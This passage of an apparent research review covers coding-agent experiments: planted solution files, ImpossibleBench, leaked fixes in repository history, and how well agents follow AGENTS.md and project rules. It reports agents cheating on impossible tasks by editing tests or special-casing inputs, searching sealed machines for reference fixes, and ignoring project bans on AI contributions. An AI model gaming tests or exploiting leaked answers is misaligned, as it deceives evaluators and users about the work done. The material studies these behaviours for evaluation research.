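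The reflection prompt printed in the appendix also includes the instruction to investigate every file, yet its interaction rate is 6.5 points below the investigation prompt's. Either the appendix misprints the prompt, or the long passage on reflection weakened the instruction.

The default prompt explicitly told the agent to look at each file, yet gpt-oss-120b didn't interact with `solution.sh` in 54% of the runs in which it had discovered it. The headline result therefore shows a failure to follow an instruction. The base prompt tests curiosity in the ordinary sense, which is whether the agent looks without being told to.

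Agents also solved the most original tasks with the prompt that produced the most interactions, 44.5% against 40.0%. The differences between neighbouring prompts are too small to mean much, but the overall rise is in the direction Engländer and colleagues expected. An instruction to explore also raised scores on the other two original benchmarks, by 1.9 points on AppWorld and 4.4 on SWE-Bench Verified. Sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, had a negligible effect on interaction.

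### Narrow fine-tuning

Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned Command A separately on terminal tasks, AppWorld tasks and software issues, using the shortest successful gpt-oss-120b trajectory for each task. They consider AppWorld the narrowest source because only about 5% of Terminal-Bench tasks resemble it, and they conclude that narrow fine-tuning reduces environmental curiosity.

On Terminal-Bench, the AppWorld-trained model interacted with the solution in 40.8% of runs, compared with 50.3% for the terminal-trained model. But it also discovered the solution less often, in 65.2% of runs compared with 79.7%. Among runs where the model discovered the solution, the interaction rates were practically identical, at 62.6% and 63.1%. On this benchmark, narrow training made the agent less likely to find the solution but didn't change how often it interacted with the solution after finding it.

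Results on AppWorld give their conclusion some support. The AppWorld-trained model saw the help text more often than the terminal-trained model but called the solution in only 3.8% of those runs, compared with 6.9% for the terminal-trained model. It also solved more of the original tasks on a single attempt (43.8% compared with 34.7%) but slightly fewer within ten attempts (62.0% compared with 64.3%). Engländer and colleagues attribute this to a narrower range of approaches. The difference at ten attempts is small, and the results of individual training runs overlap.

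These comparisons show that an agent's inclination to investigate depends partly on its training data. They can't show that fine-tuning took away an inclination the model once had, because none of them includes Command A before the task-specific training. The team also made three attempts to train the behaviour directly, for example by selecting trajectories with curious opening moves and by removing and restoring files during a run, but none raised interaction rates.

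### Overlooked or left alone?

Under the curiosity explanation, agents fail to register the solution as relevant, whereas under the restraint explanation they register it and decide they shouldn't use it. Some details of the set-up make restraint plausible. All three system prompts include the statement "You will be graded based on what happens in the terminal session" and require the agent to complete the task "all by yourself" (the same sentence rules out asking the user for help). A model that has learned not to cheat could take a file named `solution.sh` for an answer key left there by mistake.

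To check whether agents suspected a trap, Engländer and colleagues looked at runs in which an agent discovered the solution but never interacted with it. They had GLM-4.7 classify the agent's reasoning in the three turns after each discovery, and they found no case in which an agent rejected the solution as untrustworthy. Most often, the reasoning never mentioned the solution. For gpt-oss-120b, this happened in 96.8% of these runs on SWE-Bench Verified, 78.3% on AppWorld and 50.0% on Terminal-Bench. In another 44.6% of its Terminal-Bench runs, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution without planning to do anything with it.

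This is decent evidence that many agents overlooked the solution, but it doesn't rule out that some chose not to use it. None of the judge's five categories was for an agent that considers using the solution improper. The judge would probably have put such an agent under "acknowledgment without investigation" or under a preference for its own approach. The latter category accounts for 4.9% of these Terminal-Bench runs by gpt-oss-120b. A model can also avoid using a solution without writing about it.

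A test with different file names gives more direct evidence that agents aren't ignoring the solution out of restraint. On Terminal-Bench, the team put the solution steps in a file named `README.md`, which an agent would have no qualms about opening. gpt-oss-120b interacted with it in 37.5% of runs, compared with 37.1% for `solution.sh`. If the suspicious name had been the main deterrent, the rate should have risen more. On SWE-Bench Verified, the interaction rate was 7.0% for a file named `SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md` and 8.4% for `SOLUTION.sh`. That result is harder to interpret because the longer name makes the file's relevance clearer but also makes it look more like an answer key or a trap.

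The team also made the solution harder to use. Splitting it across two files left the interaction rate on Terminal-Bench at 38.3%. The rate fell to 19.6% when they encrypted the solution and supplied a decryption guide, and to 24.6% when they hid it among 50 wrong variants and supplied a checksum to identify the correct one. gpt-oss-120b solved 37.9% of tasks with the encrypted solution, compared with 44.5% with no planted solution. Following up on the unexpected information may have taken time that the model needed for the task.

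In another experiment, the scaffold sent gpt-oss-120b a message when it first discovered the file, asking whether anything it had observed could be relevant to the task. The share of runs in which the agent interacted with the file rose from 37.1% to 53.3%. When the task prompt told the agent to find and execute `solution.sh`, interaction reached 95.0% and the agent solved 81.7% of tasks. As Engländer and colleagues point out, this shows that the model can use the solution. But an instruction to execute the file also gives permission to use it, and even the question might suggest that the user would approve, so the increases could come from the agent recognizing that the file is relevant or from it believing that it is allowed to use it.

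The meaning of "curiosity" is contested. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) want to reserve the word for agents that predict how their environment will respond, improve those predictions through interaction, choose actions partly for what they will learn from them, and retain what they learned beyond the context window. One test they propose is whether an agent prefers the more informative of two actions that are about equally useful for the task. Opening `solution.sh` wouldn't pass that test, because the goal of finishing the task is enough to explain it. Interaction@k therefore measures something closer to opportunism, and a low score provides little evidence about curiosity in this stricter sense.

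### How wording changes what models exploit

Prompts can make models much more or less likely to take shortcuts without changing their coding ability. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) showed this by altering the unit tests of coding tasks to contradict the written specification, so that no honest solution could pass. In the "one-off" version of a task, one test expects a wrong value, and in the "conflicting" version, two tests require incompatible results. Agents were told not to modify the tests, so the pass rate measures how often they cheated, such as by editing a test or writing code that recognises the test input.

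The team compared four prompts on the conflicting version of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The loosest prompt asked the model to follow the specification and pass all tests. The strictest told it to evaluate the tests critically and, if it found a flawed one, to "STOP, identify them and explain why they are incorrect". GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% with an appropriate prompt. The rate for o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, fell from above 85% to 33%. Scores on the original, solvable problems didn't differ significantly between prompts.

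The stricter prompt had a smaller effect on SWE-bench tasks, which involve whole repositories. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the conflicting tasks under a strict prompt and 66% under a looser one, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and 55%. Letting agents stop and flag a task for human intervention reduced cheating more. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

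Agents generally cheated more when their scaffold gave them more tools, whereas the editor reduced interaction with planted solutions. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but lowered scores on the original tasks.

Newer models show the same sensitivity. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) reran the LiveCodeBench part with Anthropic's 5.5 models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 1.7%. On a set of 60 tasks, adding a single sentence to the system prompt cut Sonnet's cheats from 22 to between 1 and 8, depending on the sentence. The most effective was an instruction not to write special cases for tests. Even "This session is recorded.", which states no rule, reduced the count to 6. Sonnet's success on the solvable tasks didn't measurably fall.

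These experiments show that wording can make models hold back, even wording that only hints at an observer, much as the planted-solution prompts do by mentioning grading. They don't establish that restraint explains the low interaction rates, because ImpossibleBench did not test gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7, and altering a test against instructions is a clearer violation than opening a file in one's own working directory. GPT-5 also cheated on half of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks under a strict prompt, which is a reason to doubt that models of that period generally avoided shortcuts.

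### Frontier models of 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated solution injection on the frontier models of 2026, but there is plenty of evidence from benchmarks that accidentally contained the answers and from sealed environments where agents searched for answers that weren't there.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave recent models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, after removing later commits and cutting off the network. Nearly all of the eight models in the main comparison, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, tried to find the existing fix in the repository or on the machine, although no instruction suggested it. The attempts were concentrated on harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline, had only one recorded search, in a task about a build failure, where inspecting installed packages is a normal part of the work.

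Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, found similar behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Teams of up to sixteen agents wrote small programs, and the agents read a hidden test suite and a reference solution that the set-up had left accessible. In 244 further runs, decoys replaced this material, and agents still tried to reach the material in four fifths of runs. That figure is per team, so the rate for a single agent could be much lower.

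Some frontier models score higher when the answer is available to them. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compares eight models on 300 issues before and after removing later commits, which contained the reference fixes. Without those commits, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6's by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the same kind of leak inflates SWE-Bench-Pro scores by up to 6.9% for the affected models. Score changes can understate how often agents use leaked fixes, because an agent may copy a fix that it could have written itself. They also include chance variation.

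*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run in which the agent searched the project's history once, found a commit with the change it needed, followed it almost line for line, and mentioned the earlier fix in its final message. In *AuraForge* (2026), agents kept exploiting the remaining history after the researchers hid the commits with the reference code, and also recovered code from installed packages.

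These results show that agents sometimes do pursue ready-made answers. They are still compatible with a narrower version of the claim by Engländer and colleagues, that agents overlook answers they aren't looking for. An agent that searches a repository's history for a fix already suspects that one exists. Gui believes that models learned this in training environments that leaked their answers. If so, they have come to expect a fix in the history, but they may not expect a file named `solution.sh` in the working directory.

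Models also differ greatly, which a single interaction rate for "LLM agents" would hide. In a robotics study, *SEAR* (2026), 47% of the control programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol relied on a success check that happened to be available, compared with 5% of those written by Opus.

Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour also shows a problem with the interaction@k metric. Gui counts the model's lack of searching as good behaviour, but if the same model left a planted `solution.sh` unopened, interaction@k would count that as a lack of environmental curiosity.

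### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most direct experiment would vary permission and leave the planted file unchanged. One prompt would allow the agent to use any existing solution it finds, a second would forbid it, and a third, the ordinary prompt, would not mention existing solutions. The first two draw equal attention to existing solutions, so a difference in interaction between them would come from permission. If agents notice the file but hold back under the ordinary prompt, results there should be close to those under the prohibition. If agents overlook the file, both the permission and the prohibition should change the results mainly by drawing attention to existing solutions. An agent that notices the file only when the prompt mentions solutions was not holding back under the ordinary prompt.

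Researchers could also plant help that nobody would consider cheating, like the colleague's half-finished patch with a note inviting others to finish it. If agents leave useful information unused out of restraint, they should use the patch much more often than an equally helpful answer key. The README.md test is a step in this direction, but it covers one model on one benchmark.

Finally, agents need a chance to report what they find. An agent that deliberately leaves an answer key alone might well tell the user that the file is there, which would be the appropriate response in a real repository. The prompts in the planted-solution experiments told agents to write only "DONE" at the end, so an agent that chose not to use the file would have submitted the same final message as one that never noticed it.

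## Do context files such as AGENTS.md change what agents do?

The scaffold loads a context file automatically, so agents can't leave it unopened, as they often did with the planted solutions. P(surfaced) is therefore close to 1, and any effect depends on what the agent does with the text. In experiments from 2026, context files clearly changed how agents worked but had little measurable effect on how many tasks they solved.

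### What context files contain

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) summarises a survey by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues of 2,300 context files from 1,925 repositories. Of these files, 69.9% included implementation details, 67.7% described the architecture, and 62.3% gave commands for building and running the software. Only 14.5% covered security. Context files are usually short, with a median of 638 words in Voria and colleagues' own collection.

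Developers can write a context file by hand or have the agent generate one. Many scaffolds offer a command such as `/init`, which makes the agent inspect the repository and write a guide to it.

### Success with and without a context file

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich and LogicStar.ai, tested generated and developer-written context files on four agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each agent attempted each task once without a context file, once with a file generated by the agent's own recommended command, and, where one existed, once with the developers' file.

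The first 300 tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench with issues from 11 popular Python projects. None of these projects had a context file written by its developers, so the team built a second benchmark, CTXBench, with 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python repositories whose developers had written one. A language model wrote a detailed task description from each accepted change, and then tests that failed before the change and passed after it. The researchers reviewed the tests by hand and loosened the tests for 25 tasks, for example where a test required the exact wording of an error message.

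The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. Standard errors are about 3 points on SWE-bench Lite and 4 on CTXBench.

| Benchmark | Context file | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen3-30B-Coder | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | None | 59.9 | 56.6 | 47.7 | 31.1 | 48.8 |
| SWE-bench Lite | Generated | 58.7 | 54.4 | 47.6 | 32.4 | 48.3 |
| CTXBench | None | 73.2 | 65.2 | 54.3 | 45.7 | 59.6 |
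| CTXBench | Generated | 65.2 | 68.1 | 50.7 | 47.1 | 57.8 |
| CTXBench | Developers' | 70.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 53.6 | 62.0 |

Neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference compared with no file. For generated files, the p-value was 0.87 on SWE-bench Lite and 0.37 on CTXBench, and for developers' files it was 0.21. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the file had no effect.) Developers' files may still help. They raised the mean by 2.4 points, and the data are compatible with a true gain several points larger than that, or with no gain.

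Gloaguen and colleagues also write in their introduction that developers' files outperform generated ones by "a significant margin of 7% on average". The 7% is probably relative, since the means in the table differ by 4.2 percentage points, which is 7.2% of the generated files' 57.8%. Readers could easily mistake it for the advantage over having no file, which is only 2.4 points. The p-value for developers' against generated files is 0.038, but the difference would not be significant after a standard correction for the four comparisons made.

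The effect on cost was clearer. Generated files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench, and agents took two to four more steps. The paper reports that developers' files raised cost by "at most 19%", but that figure matches the average across the four agents. GPT-5.2's average cost per task rose by about 42%, from $0.38 to $0.54.

### What the agents did differently

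Agents cost more to run with a context file because they ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used more of the project's own tools. For example, they used uv, a program that manages Python packages and environments, 1.6 times per task on average when the context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. For tools specific to one repository, the averages were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05.

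These ratios probably overstate the text's influence a little, because a file that mentions uv usually belongs to a project that uses uv. But on the same tasks, agents used such tools more with the context file than without it. They could run uv even without the file, so the text only made them more likely to use it.

A context file can therefore change what an agent does without making it more successful. Further tests by Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that one reason is that instructions create work that doesn't always help the agent succeed. When they deleted the sections on testing from generated files, GPT-5.2's cost fell by 21% on CTXBench and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success.

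Codebase overviews didn't help agents find the relevant files sooner. Almost all the generated context files included an overview, except those written by GPT-5.1 mini, yet agents took about as many steps to reach a file changed by the accepted patch as they did without context files. GPT-5.1 mini took more, partly because it searched for the context file and reread it, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its context window.

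The overviews may also have repeated what agents could read elsewhere. To check this, the researchers removed all other documentation from the CTXBench repositories and reran the three cheaper agents. Without that documentation, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. So a context file may be more useful in a project with little documentation.

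The design of CTXBench may also hide some benefits of context files. Its task descriptions are unusually complete, which leaves less for a context file to contribute. When the team rewrote SWE-bench issues in the same way, GPT-5.2's success rate without a context file rose from 57.0% to 70.8%. The tests also check only whether the code works, so an agent that added the changelog entry in the invoice repository would get no credit for it, even though a maintainer might have written the context file specifically to get that entry added.

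### Newer models and the equivalence test

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tried to put an upper limit on the effect with a smaller experiment on newer models. Khatri ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, all from three Python repositories. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times under each of three conditions, for 288 runs in total. In the first condition, the agent got no context file. In the second, the prompt contained the full AGENTS.md. In the third, the prompt contained an instruction to consult a folder of short guides, which the agent could open as needed.

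| Condition | Claude Code passed | Codex passed |
|---|---|---|
| No context file | 24 of 45 (53.3%) | 30 of 51 (58.8%) |
| AGENTS.md in the prompt | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 29 of 51 (56.9%) |
| Guides to open as needed | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 27 of 51 (52.9%) |

An ordinary significance test can't show that two conditions are the same, since a non-significant result may only mean that there were too few data. An equivalence test asks instead whether the data rule out a difference larger than some margin δ. Khatri averaged the three runs of each task under each condition, took the differences between conditions, and resampled the tasks 10,000 times to get a 95% interval from L to U for the mean difference. Two conditions count as equivalent if

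−δ < L and U < δ.

An interval from −4 to +7 points, for example, would pass with a margin of 10 but not with a margin of 5. In the experiment, every interval fell within a margin of 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex.

These limits are less firm than they sound, and Khatri calls them descriptive. In a simulation of the same design with 17 tasks, a true effect of 30 points was detectable only 57% of the time, and reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks. The intervals are narrow largely because most tasks were so easy or so hard for an agent that it passed or failed them under every condition. Such tasks contribute differences of zero but provide little evidence about tasks where a hint could change the outcome. On four tasks chosen because Codex passed them only some of the time, it passed seven of twelve runs (58%) without a context file and five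 of twelve (42%) in each of the other conditions.

Khatri also examined four failures in which the agent's code failed only a few tests, and concluded that the agents lacked implementation skill rather than knowledge of the repository. In one, the agent knew the rule for a validator but connected the check incorrectly. In another, from Google's Firebase library, the task required refreshing login tokens before they expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Rerunning these two tasks with the real AGENTS.md never turned a consistent failure into a pass.

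The first example supports the conclusion better than the second. A line in AGENTS.md saying "refresh tokens before they expire" would probably have changed the agent's choice in the Firebase task. The experiment shows only that the existing files lacked information that would have made these attempts succeed. Khatri leaves open whether a file written with the task in mind would help.

One of the three files did seem to change behaviour. The AGENTS.md of opshin, a compiler, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per run without the warning and 2.4 times with it, and its average time on opshin tasks fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. With only five tasks, neither change is statistically significant, and Codex did not get faster.

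### Faster runs with AGENTS.md

A larger study did find a significant time saving. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md. The median run took 70.3 seconds with the file and 98.6 without it, a reduction of 28.6%. Median output tokens fell by 16.6%, while median input tokens hardly changed.

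Lulla and colleagues didn't test whether the code was correct, so their result can't conflict with the others on success. They inspected 50 outputs to confirm that the agent had made a serious attempt. A faster run could therefore have been more efficient or less thorough.

On effort, the results partly do conflict. The table compares runs in Codex with the developers' file to runs without it.

| Study | Model | Change with AGENTS.md |
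|---|---|---|
| Lulla and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | Median time −29%, median output tokens −17% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Steps +12%, cost +42%, reasoning tokens +20% |
| Khatri | GPT-5.5 | Tool calls unchanged, time and output tokens within 4% |

Time and cost can move in opposite directions. For example, an agent that heeds a warning about a slow test suite may finish sooner even if it takes more steps. But this less easily explains why GPT-5.2-Codex also wrote less while GPT-5.2 reasoned more.

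The earlier studies more likely disagree because their tasks and context files differed than because, as Khatri suggests, one used Codex and the other Claude models. Two of the four agents that Gloaguen and colleagues tested ran in Codex. Lulla and colleagues included only changes of up to 100 lines in up to five files, and only context files that described the project, its structure and its conventions. They suspect that such descriptions save the agent some exploration, but they did not check this in the trajectories, and the agents on CTXBench reached the relevant files no sooner with an overview. A file that mostly describes a project might still save effort on a small fix, while requiring tests and checks adds effort to any task.

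### Do agents obey the rules in real projects?

Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents follow the instructions in context files well, but their evidence is mainly about tools. Many rules concern the code itself, such as how to name a function or where to put a test. Voria and colleagues checked such rules against 6,541 commits by agents in 268 public repositories. They grouped the commits by product (GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex) rather than by model.

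They first used a language model to extract 14,902 candidate instructions from 621 versions of context files. They kept the 6,552 that were explicit, described a concrete action, and would leave a trace in the files, the commit message or the branch name if followed. "Add a changelog entry for every fix" would qualify, but "run the linter before committing" would not, because the commit wouldn't show whether the agent ran it.

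For each rule, another language model then wrote ten candidate scripts to check it and ten pairs of invented commits, with one commit in each pair obeying the rule and the other breaking it. The researchers accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and a second script largely agreed with it. This left 2,053 rules that had an accepted script and applied to at least one commit.

On average, agents followed a rule in 59.8% of the commits where it applied. But they followed 54.4% of the rules every time, 37.3% never, and only 8.3% some of the time. A developer who finds that agents obey a few rules therefore learns little about whether they obey the others.

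Part of this split comes from the method. The median rule applied to only three commits, and a rule with one applicable commit can only score 0% or 100%. But 86% of rules with at least five applicable commits still scored at one of the extremes.

Faulty scripts are a more serious problem. One of the researchers inspected 94 accepted scripts and found that only 71.3% checked the rule correctly. The most common error was to treat an example as the rule. "Name tests after their module, for example `test_dates.py`" could become a check for the file `test_dates.py`, which nearly every commit would fail. Because the error repeats, agents would appear never to follow the rule. Other scripts were too lenient and reported compliance whenever they found nothing to check. Voria and colleagues call the measured non-compliance a lower limit, but that would be true only if lenient errors outweighed strict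 ones, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't quantify the net effect.

Agents followed rules about implementation details (63.6% on average) more often than rules about testing (49.2%). Copilot's commits complied more often than Claude Code's (66.0% against 52.2%). However, the two products' context files contained different mixtures of rules, which may explain the difference.

### Rules that go against an agent's habits

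Compliance in real commits also can't show that the rule caused the behaviour. An agent that names Python functions in lower case may be following AGENTS.md or doing what it would have done anyway. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases in *Harness-IF*. They gave 12 models 60 coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each, ran every task three times, and scored each rule separately.

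To find out what models do by default, the researchers ran nine models on tasks without giving them the rule and looked for behaviour that at least five shared. A rule that opposes the default counts as "against-prior". This evidence was recoverable for fewer than half of the rules in the library, and many of the remaining labels rest on human judgement.

All 12 models followed against-prior rules less often than rules in general. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest scores, with 85.9% overall and 78.6% on against-prior rules, and GPT-5.5 scored 83.1% and 77.0%. The average gap was 5.8 points. This comparison understates the effect, because the overall score includes the against-prior rules, which make up about 52% of the verdicts. If R is the average success rate on the remaining rules, then

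0.778 ≈ 0.52 × 0.720 + 0.48 × R,

which gives R ≈ 0.84. Models therefore followed rules that went against their habits about 72% of the time, and other rules about 84% of the time.

The exact percentages depend on which model does the scoring. GPT-5.2 helped decide 86.8% of the verdicts, and when Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged a sample, the two models agreed on only 62.1% of the 116 verdicts that could be compared. The gap is more trustworthy, since it also appeared on the rules that a program could check without a language model, for every model tested.

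### Does it matter where a rule stands?

In *Harness-IF*, rules appeared in the system prompt, a project file such as CLAUDE.md, the user's request, or the description of a tool or skill. Models followed 79.1% of the rules in project files, 73.6% of those in system prompts and 54.5% of those in user requests. These differences can't be attributed to placement alone, because different places held different rules, and all the rules in user requests were against-prior.

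A separate pilot by Huang and colleagues did control for the content of the rules. They put two incompatible rules in different places, recorded which one the agent followed, and switched the rules' places in other runs. The pilot covered four pairs of rules and nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In 889 runs, the agent clearly followed one rule over the other.

The researchers summarised these contests with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each place a strength s such that

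P(a rule in place i beats one in place j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))).

| Place | Strength | Chance that a rule in a project file beats it |
|---|---|---|
| Project file | 0.65 | — |
| User's request | 0.60 | 51% |
| System prompt | 0.57 | 52% |
| Tool description | −0.53 | 76% |
| Skill description | −1.29 | 87% |

The strengths come from the pilot, and the percentages are calculated with the formula. By these figures, a context file carried about as much weight as the user's request and considerably more than a tool or skill description. If AGENTS.md in the invoice repository specified one style of changelog entry and the developer asked for another, the agent would follow the developer's request only about half the time.

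This result applies only when rules conflict, and agents may usually follow the rules in a place even if they tend to override them when rules elsewhere contradict them. Models obeyed 78.6% of the rules in skill descriptions when nothing contradicted them. The main experiment never moved a rule between places, so it didn't test whether agents follow the same uncontested rule less often in one place than in another. The pilot's conflicts were all about style, and only six of the nine models individually showed the full order.

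## Do agents follow project rules and needs that the task does not state?

Context files give the agent some project rules, but many others are written only in contribution guides or can only be inferred from the existing code. Tests rarely check these rules, so an agent in the invoice repository could write a second date parser, leave out the changelog entry and still pass the tests. To catch such flaws, researchers have asked people to review patches or have written separate checks for each rule.

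An agent can do badly on these checks because it cannot comply, because it didn't look for the rule, or because nobody told it that compliance counted.

### Patches that pass tests but fail review

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test scores with human review on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing library hypothesis. The issues had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold, and 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points) passed the developers' tests, which the agent couldn't see. METR's researchers then reviewed one run for each of 15 issues. They judged that none of the 15 patches, including the four that had passed all the tests, could be merged into the projects without further work.

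| Problem | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or substandard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that the four passing patches would need an average of 26 minutes of repair each. One patch added a function that cuts a string at the boundaries of visible characters, so that an emoji made of several parts counts as one. The library already had a function for counting such characters, which the human developer's version calls, but the agent wrote its own loop.

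METR told the agent in its prompt to test its work and run any linters (programs that check code for style errors), but didn't mention the project's documentation standards, so the documentation may be missing only because nobody asked for it. The linting errors are harder to explain this way. METR also says it made little effort to elicit the agent's best performance, and that a prompt written for the project, with good examples, might have narrowed the gap.

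In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided every model's merge rate by 0.68, which turns a merge rate of 34% into a score of 50%.

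After this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions averaged 24.2 points lower than scores based on tests, compared with 34.9 points lower without it. These figures imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and about 23% would have been merged. The baseline of 68% is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. A 95% interval for the baseline runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points.

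Only some of the rejections were about unstated rules. Maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to fix the issue or broke other code, problems that the tests had missed. They rejected others for poor code quality, which includes ignoring the project's standards. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models. At METR's request, the maintainers did not count missing tests against the patches, since nobody had asked the agents to write any.

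METR says explicitly that it isn't claiming the models were incapable of passing review. The models had one attempt and no reviewer comments to respond to, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches. METR thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the quality problems. The study can't show whether the agents had read the standards they broke.

### Do agents look for the rules?

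In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules in Open-Source Communities*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) recorded what agents read. Their benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, contains 106 issues from 49 repositories with rules about AI-generated contributions. Some projects ban them. Others require contributors to disclose AI use, run certain checks, or leave a step such as opening the pull request (the proposal to merge a change) to a human. Voria and colleagues note in their study of context files that the benchmark doesn't cover broader development rules.

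Yang and colleagues asked four agents to fix issues, commit each change and write a pull request description. When given no hint about the rules, the agents opened the file with the relevant rule in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%), excluding issues where the scaffold loaded the rule automatically. Of the 248 violations, 242 happened in runs where the agent never opened that file. Because agents so rarely read the rule, those that complied were mostly following their own habits. With the same scaffold, GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 92% of runs and GPT-5.3-Codex in 4%.

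Yang and colleagues then tried three kinds of help. In the first, they added a sentence to AGENTS.md reminding the agent that the project had an AI policy. In the second, they quoted the relevant rule there word for word. In the third, after the agent had finished, they told it which rule it had broken and asked it to fix its submission. The table shows the percentage of runs that complied. The "after feedback" rows include runs that had complied from the start.

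| Rule | Help | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use | None | 23 | 17 | 40 | 37 |
| | Rule quoted | 20 | 60 | 76 | 77 |
| | After feedback | 81 | 55 | 96 | 97 |
| Run required checks | None | 54 | 4 | 92 | 42 |
| | Rule quoted | 46 | 8 | 92 | 42 |
| | After feedback | 97 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Refuse where AI is banned | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
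| | Rule quoted | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| | After feedback | 13 | 7 | 0 | 23 |

Nearly all the agents ran the checks after one message, so they were able to. Quoting the rule in AGENTS.md had no such effect, so missing information wasn't the only obstacle. Yang and colleagues' results support a rise in verification to 90–100% only for feedback, although their introduction also claims it for a reminder and for a quotation.

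Disclosure improved with a quotation for three of the four models. Some of the remaining failures may have occurred because the models lacked the reliable information about their own identity that they needed to disclose it truthfully. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, sometimes signed their work as Claude. Yang and colleagues suggest that the scaffold should fill in the model's name, since it has that information.

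Almost no agent refused to contribute to a project that bans AI contributions, even after getting feedback that cited the ban and included a request to withdraw. This may be because the project's rule conflicted with the user's request for a fix, since declining takes one sentence and is hardly beyond the agents' ability. A user might want the patch only for a private copy of the project, and the runs took place in a sandbox where nothing reached the maintainers. Only an explicit refusal counted as a success, so an agent that wrote the patch and warned the user about the ban would still have failed.

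Yang and colleagues also argue that more capable models resist withdrawal more strongly, but the evidence is thin. GPT-5.5 withdrew in 0 of 30 runs and GPT-5.3-Codex in 2 of 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.5 was also the only model that ever refused when the rule was quoted in advance.

### Telling agents where the rules are

Truong, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, tested whether agents follow explicitly stated project rules. They extracted 823 mandatory rules from the documentation of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified and wrote a small program to check each one, by inspecting either the patch or the commands that the agent ran. The agents worked on all 500 issues and had to prepare a complete pull request for each. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each run in both mini-SWE-agent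 and OpenHands.

In one condition, the prompt gave the web address of the project's rules and told the agent to consult them before starting. Agents tried to do so in only 28.9% of runs, and rule text reached the context window in 12.6%. More than half of the attempts retrieved nothing, partly because the scaffold cut off long outputs and agents mishandled special characters. Under METR's guidelines, failures caused by the cut-off would count as spurious failures.

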